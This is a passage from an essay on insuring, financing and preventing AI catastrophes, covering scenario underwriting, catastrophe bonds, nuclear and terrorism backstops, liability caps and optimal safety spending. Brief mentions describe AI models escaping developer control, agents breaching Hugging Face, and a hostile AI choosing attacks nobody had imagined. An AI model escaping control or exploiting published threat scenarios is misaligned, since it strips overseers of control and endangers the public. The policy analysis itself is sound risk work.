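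Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same for AI, regularly and on a larger scale. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on past losses sees only what has already happened, and so tends to assume that nothing worse is possible. Carpenter and colleagues want to move as many catastrophes as possible from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where underwriters (the people who price insurance) can work on them. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body, would run the process:

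1. The agency writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe, including who does what, in which order, and where people or machines could have acted differently.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real incidents and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and real events into one estimate of the risk.
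5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars that carry 5,000 passengers. The expected annual damage is λξ, where λ is the expected number of such attacks a year and ξ is the average damage from one. If underwriters put the chance of an attack at 1 in 2,000 a year and the damage at $20 billion, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

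Now let π be the chance that an analyst would have considered this attack without the exercise. On average she misses

(1 − π)λξ

of the expected damage. If π is 20%, she misses $8 million a year from this one scenario, and the gaps add up over every scenario that she overlooks.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters separate because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Skeptical underwriters can read a story about the end of the world and still judge it very unlikely. The method could reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. It could also help prevent disasters, because a step-by-step story shows where someone might intervene. In the subway example, the authorities could watch for suspicious requests to AI systems and check laboratories for the ingredients.

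The Atlanta exercise is a good precedent for estimating damage, but a weak one for estimating odds. The Treasury asked insurers what the bomb would cost, not how likely the attack was, and they could answer from their records of the buildings and workers they insure in the area. For the AI version, underwriters would have to estimate both, and their records would help little with the odds.

Adding detail to a scenario can make its probability harder to use in setting a premium. Knowing the street corner and wind direction helps an insurer calculate the damage from a bomb, but the chance of an attack at that exact corner on that morning is practically zero. Underwriters need the combined probability of all similar attacks anywhere in the country. They must decide which attacks count as similar and avoid counting the same risk twice when scenarios overlap.

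Nobody can check the estimates until a catastrophe happens. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors about damage but assume they average out to zero. If most underwriters share a blind spot and guess ten times too low, further rounds will repeat the mistake. The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent. Its designers acknowledge that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and that damage to a power grid can spread to transport and finance.

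Carpenter and colleagues note that a hostile AI system might also read the published scenarios and choose a form of attack that nobody had imagined, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret. But secrecy conflicts with the fifth step of their procedure and could limit what insurers at different companies learn from one another.

Even perfect estimates of the risk would solve only one of the insurer's problems. In the example of 1,000 policies, the insurer knew that the chance of a shared failure was exactly 0.1%, but it still couldn't pay $1 trillion. Better estimates would help it set a premium and decide how many policies it could safely sell. They would be most useful for mid-sized disasters, such as a hacking attack that costs $5 billion, which insurers have enough money to cover but don't because they are unsure what to charge.

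### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of extra protection against a Florida hurricane for three years. It sets up a separate company, which sells investors $100 million of bonds and keeps the money in safe securities. The investors receive the interest on those securities plus a premium from the insurer. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, the insurer takes some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back after three years.

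Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money before the disaster, so the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether it will be paid, as the buyer of a credit default swap does. Investors like these bonds because hurricanes have little to do with recessions or share prices, so adding a few diversifies an ordinary portfolio.

An AI developer, or an insurer that covers one, could sell bonds of the same kind to pay for an AI catastrophe. But investors would find these bonds much less attractive, because they would probably lose money on them at the same time as their shares fell. If the chance of losing the whole investment is 1% a year, an investor breaks even on average with a premium of one percentage point. If the catastrophe would also cut her consumption by a quarter, then with a γ of 4, each dollar she loses in it is worth about 3.2 times as much to her, so she needs a premium of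 about 3.2 points.

An AI catastrophe bond would also need a trigger, the event that entitles the seller to keep the investors' money. A hurricane bond can use the wind speed at certain weather stations, but none of the obvious triggers for AI works as well.

| Trigger | When the bond pays | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's own losses | Claims against the developer or its insurer pass a set sum | Lawsuits may outlast the bond, and the developer has less reason to be careful |
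| Losses across the industry | Insurers' total AI claims pass a set sum | Exclusions keep many AI losses out of the total |
| A physical measurement | Deaths or hours of power failure pass a set number | The number doesn't show whether AI was the cause |
| An AI incident | A model escapes its developer's control, for example | The incident may do little harm, and the developer holds most of the evidence |

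A bond triggered by an AI incident could easily pay when there has been no catastrophe, or fail to pay when there has been one. A bond that paid whenever a model escaped would have paid after the Hugging Face breach, although nothing close to a catastrophe followed. A terrorist, on the other hand, might use a model to design a virus that kills millions and leave no record of doing so. Investors could then argue that the virus was natural and that they should get their money back.

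The contract could avoid the question of cause by paying after any pandemic that kills more than a set number of people. The developer would receive money quickly, but it would also be paying for protection against natural pandemics, for which nobody would hold it responsible. A panel of experts could instead decide whether AI caused the pandemic. Investors would have to trust the panel, and it might take months to decide, while victims needed money immediately.

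Buying these catastrophe bonds would not protect an owner of AI shares, because the buyer takes on the seller's risk. If she bought one from the developer whose shares she owned, a single disaster could wipe out both investments.

The market is also small compared with the largest losses. Insurance-linked securities, which include catastrophe bonds and other arrangements, came to about $120 billion at the start of 2026. If investors moved all of that money from hurricane and earthquake risk to AI risk, it would cover 12% of a $1 trillion loss.

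## How finance handles nuclear, terrorist, pandemic and banking disasters

Long before AI, private insurers faced risks too large for them to cover alone, and governments usually ended up sharing the losses. A government can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt from decades of taxes, so unlike an insurer, it doesn't need to hold the money in advance. This works better for some disasters than for others.

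### Nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors. A reactor's owner must pay for harm to the public and gives up most legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, but the act limits what the industry owes for an accident.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner must first buy the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million, so the limit is

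$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

Reactor owners make the pooled payments only after an accident and pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

If losses exceed these two layers, Congress has committed itself only to deciding whether more relief is needed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Victims therefore have no guarantee of public money for losses above the cap on the owners' liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 proposal for insuring AI, nevertheless describes the government as covering those losses.

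The first layer worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, out of the $140 million available at the time. No American accident has required the pooled payments, so they are untested.

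The American scheme would have covered about half the damage from the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for a similar American accident, because three reactors released radiation and each would trigger its own round of pooled payments.

Fukushima also exposed a weakness in collecting money after an accident. By May 2012 all of Japan's reactors were offline. Under a scheme like the American one, their owners would have had to pay while the reactors were earning nothing.

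Japanese law put no cap on what TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had to pay. TEPCO's shares lost about 90% of their value within the year, but the government still had to provide the money for victims and take control of the company.

### Terrorism

Before September 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism, according to Hemenway's *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026). The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Insurers and reinsurers then abandoned the market, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Banks were reluctant to finance large buildings without terrorism cover, so in 2002 Congress created a federal program to share terrorism losses with insurers.

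Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover under the program. The Treasury contributes only if its secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered, and the Treasury then pays 80% of its remaining losses. If an insurer collected $1 billion in those premiums and owes $700 million after an attack, it pays $300 million and the Treasury pays $400 million. The program covers at most $100 billion of losses a year. The Treasury can later recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

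The program has kept terrorism insurance on sale, but it has never paid a claim, as its supporters noted in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. Congress must also keep renewing it. A two-week lapse around the start of 2015 put some borrowers in technical default and slowed financing, according to BOMA International (2026), a building owners' association that was lobbying for renewal.

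The federal terrorism insurance backstop is currently set to expire at the end of 2027. The House voted in June 2026 to extend it by seven years, and the Senate passed its own extension on 28 September, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026). The two versions differ on key thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026).

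If terrorists used an AI model to attack a city, the program could cover some of the damage. It wouldn't cover the same damage caused by a model that had escaped its developer's control, because the law defines terrorism as something people do to coerce a population or government.

### Pandemics

Business-interruption insurance replaces income when a business has to close, usually after a fire or flood. When governments closed businesses in 2020, many owners claimed for the lost income. Insurers replied that a virus had not physically damaged the premises, and many American policies also excluded viruses. Most American courts sided with the insurers. Britain's Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders in January 2021, because some British policies covered closures caused by disease.

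Insurers could not have covered every business's pandemic losses. An American trade group estimated in 2020 that small businesses alone were losing hundreds of billions of dollars a month, while the country's property and casualty insurers had about $800 billion of capital to back all their policies. The federal government instead lent businesses about $800 billion through its Paycheck Protection Program and forgave most of the loans.

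In 2017 the World Bank tried to raise money for a pandemic in advance. It sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, which worked like the catastrophe bonds in the previous section, and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps. Holders of the riskier bonds earned more than 11 percentage points above a standard interest rate, but they could lose their investment if an outbreak met conditions on its length, death toll, growth and spread between countries.

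An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people without triggering the World Bank's pandemic bonds, because too few people died in a second country. Covid triggered them only in April 2020, after it had killed more than 100,000 people. The bonds and swaps paid about $196 million to 64 poor countries, or about $3 million each on average. The World Bank later dropped plans for a second issue.

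The strict conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks, but they also delayed payouts when countries could have used the money to contain the virus. Such a delay would do more harm in a fast-moving AI catastrophe.

### Banking crises

Banks fail together partly because they hold similar assets and lend to one another, and partly because frightened depositors withdraw their money before finding out which banks are sound. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. The bank had invested in long-term bonds that had lost value, and it couldn't sell enough of them to repay everyone.

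Central banks limit such panics by lending cash to banks that have good assets but can't sell them quickly. Governments also insure deposits and sometimes invest in banks. During the 2008 crisis, the US Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and eventually recovered about $275 billion, but the rescue didn't prevent a severe recession.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money to make rescues less likely. International rules set a basic minimum of 7% of assets, weighted by risk, with more for the largest banks. A bank with $100 of loans and $7 of shareholders' money can lose $7 before its depositors are at risk.

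A similar rule for AI developers would protect the public much less. A bank's losses on its loans can't exceed what it lent, but the harm from an AI system can be many times what its developer owns. Central-bank lending would help if an industry shutdown caused a panic among banks that had financed data centers, but it can't replace workers killed or power stations destroyed in a catastrophe.

Rescues also rarely help shareholders. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment, even though the government protected all its depositors, including those above the usual insurance limit. The government charged larger banks about $16 billion to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors there and at another failed bank. So even if a government rescue is likely, owners of AI shares can't treat it as a hedge.

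### Climate losses

Climate change raises losses over decades, so insurers can adjust their prices or leave a region before the worst happens. State Farm, California's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new home insurance applications there in May 2023, citing wildfire risk and building costs. Homeowners who can't find a private policy can turn to the state's FAIR Plan, a pool that insurers must support. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the plan ran short of money and collected $1 billion from those insurers, who could pass half of it on to their customers.

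The federal flood insurance program shows the risk of a government charging too little for insurance. For years many of its customers paid less than their expected losses, so it had to borrow from the Treasury. Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt in 2017, but the program still owes more than $20 billion. Low premiums also give people less reason to leave places that flood often.

When insurers withdraw, homeowners at least learn that the danger is growing, and they have time to move or make their houses safer. AI developers might not see losses rise before a catastrophe.

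| Risk | Size | Speed | Correlation | Loss history | Who can pay | Anyone left to be paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident | More than $90 billion at Fukushima | Days, then decades of cleanup | Mostly one region, but other reactors may have to close | A few severe accidents | Insurers, reactor owners, the state | Yes |
| Terrorist attack | More than $30 billion for insurers in 2001 | Minutes or hours | Usually one city | Many attacks, very few this large | Insurers and the state | Yes |
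| Pandemic | Trillions of dollars | Weeks to years | Nearly every country at once | Several in the past century | Mainly states | Yes, though millions may die |
| Banking crisis | Hundreds of billions in rescues, more in lost output | Hours to months | High, through loans and panic | Centuries of crises | Central banks, states, surviving banks | Yes |
| Climate losses | Tens of billions for one fire or storm | Decades, with sudden disasters | High within a region | Long, but a poor guide to the future | Insurers, homeowners, the state | Yes |
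| Survivable AI catastrophe | Unknown, perhaps trillions | Perhaps hours, perhaps months | Possibly every user of a model | None | The state, if it can still tax and borrow | Yes |
| Extinction-level outcome | No meaningful sum | Unknown | Complete | None | Nobody | No |

A survivable AI catastrophe might spread as widely as a pandemic and as fast as a bank run, with even less loss history than nuclear power.

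### Copying the nuclear scheme

AI developers want far more liability insurance than they can buy. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth".

Most proposals for filling the gap start from the Price-Anderson Act. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

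*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models be liable for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Only the developer would have to pay, up to a cap set by law. Investors would then face more risk on shares in developers and less on shares in the cloud companies and businesses that use their models.

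Trout would also require developers to buy insurance. The companies that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for that danger in advance. Insurers would have reason to inspect developers and fund safety research, as nuclear insurers do.

For losses too large to insure, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover developers and charge a fee each time they train a large model. Suppose the training run creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of $2 trillion in uninsured damage. The fee would be

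0.0001 × $2 trillion = $200 million.

A developer could lower its fee by making the model safer or smaller. The old nuclear fees depended only on a plant's power output, so they gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully.

The government would estimate the damage and survey experts, including developers, about the odds. To encourage honest answers, it would pay people whose answers turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In the simplest version, an answer earns

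log(share who gave it / average share predicted).

If 30% of experts give an answer that respondents expected only 15% to give, each expert who gave it earns log 2. Experts don't gain by lying if enough others are honest. But developers would save money by understating the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The developer might then exaggerate the danger, because that would raise its competitors' fees.

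Experts who share a mistake will be rewarded for it, as in a self-resolving prediction market. Disagreement among the experts could also make the fee almost arbitrary. If they differed over the 1-in-10,000 chance as widely as Hubinger and the superforecasters do over extinction, the $200 million fee could fall to less than $1 million.

Trout would spend some of the money on safety research through a matching formula that rewards projects with many supporters. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $100 million, the government adds nothing. If four give $25 million each, the project receives

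(√25 + √25 + √25 + √25)² = $400 million,

with $300 million from the government. Developers would have a strong reason to cooperate on research that helps them all, but also a reason to disguise one contribution as several.

Other proposals follow the nuclear model more closely. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an industry report that suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with the government covering losses beyond both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a backstop, but only after building a database of AI incidents to give the government some idea of the risks it would be insuring.

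*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a promise made in advance lets the government ask for security measures and financial contributions in return. After a catastrophe, it would have much less time to bargain.

The law would also need to define an AI catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and who decides.

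Compensating victims would be even harder after an international catastrophe. An American backstop might not pay foreign victims, and their own countries might have no AI developers to tax. Nuclear treaties offer a partial model. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention provides for at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million from the country responsible and €300 million from member states together. These minimums total only €1.5 billion.

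### Making developers pay for near misses

Law professor Gabriel Weil wants to use the courts to solve the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of AI's expected harm comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

Weil's solution is to punish smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A court would make the developer compensate the victims and then add punitive damages, which are meant to deter rather than compensate. Let H be the damage from an uninsurable catastrophe, p the chance that the developer's conduct causes it, and q the chance that the same conduct causes a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. The developer faces the full expected cost of the catastrophe if the punitive damages are

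pH / q.

With a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected damage is $100 million. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the court should add $10 billion. If it is 1 in 10,000, the court should add $1 trillion, which few companies could pay.

The proposal therefore works best if near misses are fairly common. If a dangerous system causes no smaller accidents before a catastrophe, there is nothing to sue over beforehand. Weil acknowledged this limit in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute. He also accepted, in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might prevent the small accidents without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also lower that risk.

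The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how difficult this would be. A jury would have to estimate the chance that similar conduct leads to a catastrophe, and even experts disagree widely about that. Trout expects estimates to vary so much from court to court that developers might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety. He also warns that such large punitive damages may violate the constitutional right to due process.

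Weil now proposes combining punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. But several states, including California, don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages. Where that rule applies, the developer, and therefore its shareholders, would have to pay them.

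A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would also impose strict liability. It would void contracts that force others, such as customers, to cover a developer's losses.

### Does a cap encourage risk-taking?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say its liability cap subsidizes nuclear power by sparing owners the full cost of a severe accident. To see how a cap could affect an AI developer, suppose the developer has $80 billion of equity and a 1% annual chance of causing $300 billion of damage. The table shows the most it would spend each year to remove that risk if its owners cared only about money and insurers charged exactly what they expected to pay in claims.

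| Rule | Loss the developer faces | Most it would spend on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | $80 billion, everything it has | $0.8 billion a year |
| Cap of $20 billion | $20 billion | $0.2 billion a year |
| Cap of $200 billion, with compulsory insurance for all of it | A premium of $2 billion a year | $2 billion a year |
| Developer pays for all the damage | $300 billion | $3 billion a year |

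A low liability cap makes the developer less careful, but a high cap with compulsory insurance can make it more careful than no cap would, because the developer pays premiums in advance for damage that would otherwise exceed its means. Trout's answer to the critics is therefore a good one if insurers can provide the cover. They can't easily cover $200 billion, which is more than a quarter of the reinsurance industry's projected capital for 2026.

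The answer is also weaker now that developers are worth so much more. Trout wrote in 2024 that the cap should be well above what a developer could pay, and doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading. Much of that value might disappear after a disaster, but a $200 billion cap could still spare its shareholders some losses.

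Liability caps can also fail under political pressure. US law limited BP's liability for most economic damage from the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill to $75 million. BP waived the limit and eventually paid more than $60 billion in total, so the cap did not protect its shareholders.

Pooled payments also answer the critics, because they give companies a reason to watch each other. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, an accident at one would cost each of the others $4 billion. Nuclear operators already have something like this. Members of their mutual insurer have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety practices. According to Trout, the institute once helped get a utility's two top executives removed by telling the company's board and the NRC about warnings the two had ignored.

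This reply is only partly convincing for AI. Most nuclear utilities supplied separate regions, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, while AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The developer at fault in the example would also pay only a fifth of the pool, and sharing the cost this way makes each company less careful about its own accidents unless the others can monitor it well.

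A pool also weakens diversification for investors. Without one, rival developers might gain customers after one developer's disaster, but in a pool they would each have to help pay for it. If the accident shut down the whole industry, as happened with Japan's nuclear reactors, they might be unable to pay.

Refusing to create a backstop wouldn't remove the subsidy either. If developers expect a rescue anyway, they already have less reason to be careful. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), this problem arises in AI only if the disaster is large enough to require an emergency response and the government considers the industry too important to let fail. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to withhold help after a major disaster, so they may as well charge for it beforehand.

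CSIS says its proposed backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. That is true of the government's accounts, but the backstop could lead developers to take more risks, and the public would bear those risks even in years without a disaster.

### Where the government's money runs out

A government can pay far more than the insurance industry, but only what it can tax or borrow after the event. Let T be the most tax it can collect each year, S the spending it can't cut, r the interest rate on its debt, g the economy's growth rate and B its existing debt. If r is greater than g, the most it can still borrow is roughly

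(T − S) / (r − g) − B.

Take a country about the size of the United States, with a $30 trillion economy and $30 trillion of debt. Suppose it can collect at most $7.5 trillion a year in taxes, must spend $6.9 trillion before interest, and pays an interest rate one percentage point above its growth rate. It could then borrow another

0.6 / 0.01 − 30 = $30 trillion.

That is about 42 times the reinsurance industry's capital. But if a catastrophe permanently reduced tax revenue by 4%, T would fall to $7.2 trillion and the government could not borrow any more. The same would happen if frightened lenders raised r by one percentage point. Nobody knows the real limits for the United States, but the government's ability to pay for a catastrophe shrinks as the catastrophe gets worse.

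A government can also create money in its own currency, so it can pay every dollar it owes, but it can't guarantee what those dollars will buy. If a catastrophe has destroyed factories and killed workers, creating more money mostly raises the price of what is left, and survivors could be paid in full and still be much poorer. Inflation hurt holders of government bills in the same way during the Second World War.

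Extinction would leave no taxpayers or lenders to fund compensation and no victims to receive it. Trout says in a footnote that governments are "also judgment-proof" against existential risks. For extinction, his proposed fee would work only as a tax on risk, but it could still be useful because developers would pay it beforehand and could lower it by making their systems safer.

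## Lowering the risk as an owner

No government charges developers a fee for dangerous training runs, but investors could try to pressure the developers by voting on directors and shareholder proposals or by declining to buy shares.

### Why only prevention is left

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes three ways of dealing with a possible loss. A homeowner who fears fire can buy insurance, which pays her if one happens. She can install sprinklers, which make a fire less destructive. Or she can replace her old wiring, which makes a fire less likely.

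Three kinds of measures are worth considering for a survivable AI catastrophe. Put options and liability policies pay some people afterwards. Vaccine stockpiles and spare power equipment reduce the harm. Testing models before release and guarding them against theft make the catastrophe less likely.

Prevention is the only way to deal with the risk of extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to pay and the loss is total by definition, so nobody can make it smaller. A shelter that kept enough people alive to rebuild would count as prevention, since it would lower the probability of extinction by turning it into a survivable catastrophe.

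The blog Healthcare Economist sets out the standard problem. Someone with wealth W, who could lose L, spends e on prevention, which lowers the chance of loss p(e). Her expected utility is

p(e) × U(W − L − e) + (1 − p(e)) × U(W − e).

She should keep spending on prevention until the next dollar's reduction in p, multiplied by how much worse off the loss would make her, is worth no more than the dollar. Unlike insurance, prevention leaves her even poorer if the loss happens anyway, because she has spent e and needs money most then. This drawback disappears with extinction, since she wouldn't be alive to need the money.

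Ordinary insurance theory is also misleading for things that money can't replace. Cook and Graham extended it to such possessions, which a person may sensibly insure for little and still pay a great deal to protect. Most parents wouldn't insure a child's life for millions of dollars, but they would spend a lot to keep the child safe. The lack of demand for a contract that pays after a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence of how much people would pay to avoid one.

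### How much prevention is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from Covid, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP while people and governments tried to limit the deaths. If the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large, spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be reasonable. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount for Covid.

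American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. To turn this into a budget, Jones needed to know how much risk the money would remove. He assumed that if each person spends x, the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

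Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest fraction of it that spending could remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that fraction. (In the paper, α is multiplied by the population, N, but N is 1.) Because of the exponential, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The danger comes once, after T years, and everyone who survives it lives out the rest of their life.

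| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Fraction that money could remove, φ | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of that fraction removed by spending one year's entire GDP, ξ | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The baseline gives α = −10 × log(1 − 0.5), or about 6.93. In ten years a typical 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so the value of her remaining life falls to $7.5 million, which after discounting is about 122 times a year's consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, the best share of GDP to spend, s, then solves

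e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)² ≈ 4.23 × (1 − s)².

The optimal spending on safety is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The first dollar buys $4.23 worth of safety, but later dollars buy less, and at 15.8% the next dollar buys only a dollar's worth. Spending this much removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

Optimal spending stays above 5% of GDP when Jones changes one assumption at a time. It is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures exclude people who haven't been born. Including one future generation as large as today's population raises the optimum to 29.5%.

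Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain number from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, or about $2.4 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. Spending at least 1% a year, about $300 billion, was worthwhile in 65.1% of the simulations.

### When the best amount is zero

In 33.1% of the simulations, the best amount to spend on prevention was nothing. In less than 2%, it was above zero but below 1% of GDP, and in the rest it was at least 1% of GDP.

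Spending is worthless when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which happens if

αφδ₀ × (value of remaining life, in years of consumption) < 1.

With the other numbers at their baseline, this means an initial risk below about 0.24% over the decade. Some of the forecasts described earlier are above that level and others are below it. The table shows the results of putting each forecast into Jones's equation, with the forecasts for 2100 spread evenly over the years.

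| Whose estimate | Extinction risk over ten years | Best share of GDP to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.05% | 0% |
| Median AI specialist, 2022 | 0.39% | 5.6% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | 10% | 40% |

An investor who accepts the whole model but agrees with the superforecasters can conclude that nobody should spend anything on prevention, at least if she ignores future generations. Prevention would also not be worth paying for in the baseline if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable part.

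Those last two numbers are the weakest part of the estimate. Economists have decades of evidence on what people pay to avoid risks to their lives, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. The 65.1% therefore depends on the ranges Jones chose. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying he can't give the exact right number.

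The qualitative result doesn't depend on this one model. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even if governments care only about people alive today.

### Infinite losses and competing disasters

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), writing about climate change, reached a more extreme conclusion, which he called a dismal theorem. He argued that if the probability of very bad outcomes doesn't fall fast enough as they get worse, society should be willing to give up almost everything to guard against them.

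In a simplified version, suppose the chance that consumption falls below a small fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^k. Each time c halves, the outcome becomes 2^k times less likely, but an extra dollar in it becomes 2^γ times more valuable. If k is no larger than γ, the dollar's value grows at least as fast as the odds shrink, so the average value of a dollar set aside for the future is infinite. In Weitzman's case, the odds shrink more slowly because scientists have too little data to rule out terrible outcomes, so the result holds for any γ above zero.

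William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs both this slow decline in the odds and a utility formula in which the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if that formula were true, since they accept small risks of death for modest benefits. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if the value of an extra dollar has any upper limit, the amount worth paying is finite, though it may still be large. Weitzman himself suggested using the value of a life to set such a limit. Jones does roughly this, which is why his answers are large but finite. The theorem is a good warning that the answer depends heavily on outcomes nobody has observed, but governments can't use it to decide how much to spend.

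AI is also one of several possible catastrophes. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that it can be a mistake to prevent every disaster that would be worth preventing on its own. Suppose a society faces three similar disasters that would cut consumption. It would pay 20% of its consumption forever to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 15%. Each is worth removing by itself, but with a γ of 2, the society does best to remove two and leave the third.

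The reason is that the costs compound while the benefits only add up. After paying to remove two disasters, the society has 28% less to consume, so giving up another 15% hurts more than it would have at the start. With a γ of 4, the society should remove only one disaster. Whether a country should spend 8% of GDP on AI risk therefore depends on what it would also spend on pandemics and nuclear war. This matters much less if the spending on AI risk is 1% of GDP.

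### Why one investor won't pay

Jones asks how much society as a whole should spend on AI safety. A single investor has much less reason to spend, because other people get nearly all the benefit. In his baseline, the first dollar buys $4.23 worth of safety, but that benefit is spread over 340 million Americans, so the spender gets back about one hundred-millionth of a dollar. A pension fund that spent that dollar on behalf of 250,000 members would recover about a third of a cent for all of them combined.

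Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) analyzed a version of this problem in which one person's carelessness can harm others, as when an infected computer spreads a virus. If people can't coordinate, each spends too little on prevention. Insurance deductibles help somewhat.

An investor can vote her shares at almost no cost. Whether she would want to use those votes to slow an AI developer down depends on what else she owns.

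### The universal owner's calculation

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its returns depend on the whole economy more than on any one company. James Hawley and Andrew Williams popularized the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). If such an investor owns a factory and the fishery downstream, it loses money when the factory's pollution harms the fishery. It should then tell the factory to stop polluting, even if that lowers the factory's profits. By the same reasoning, a diversified fund should restrain an AI developer whose gains endanger the rest of its portfolio.

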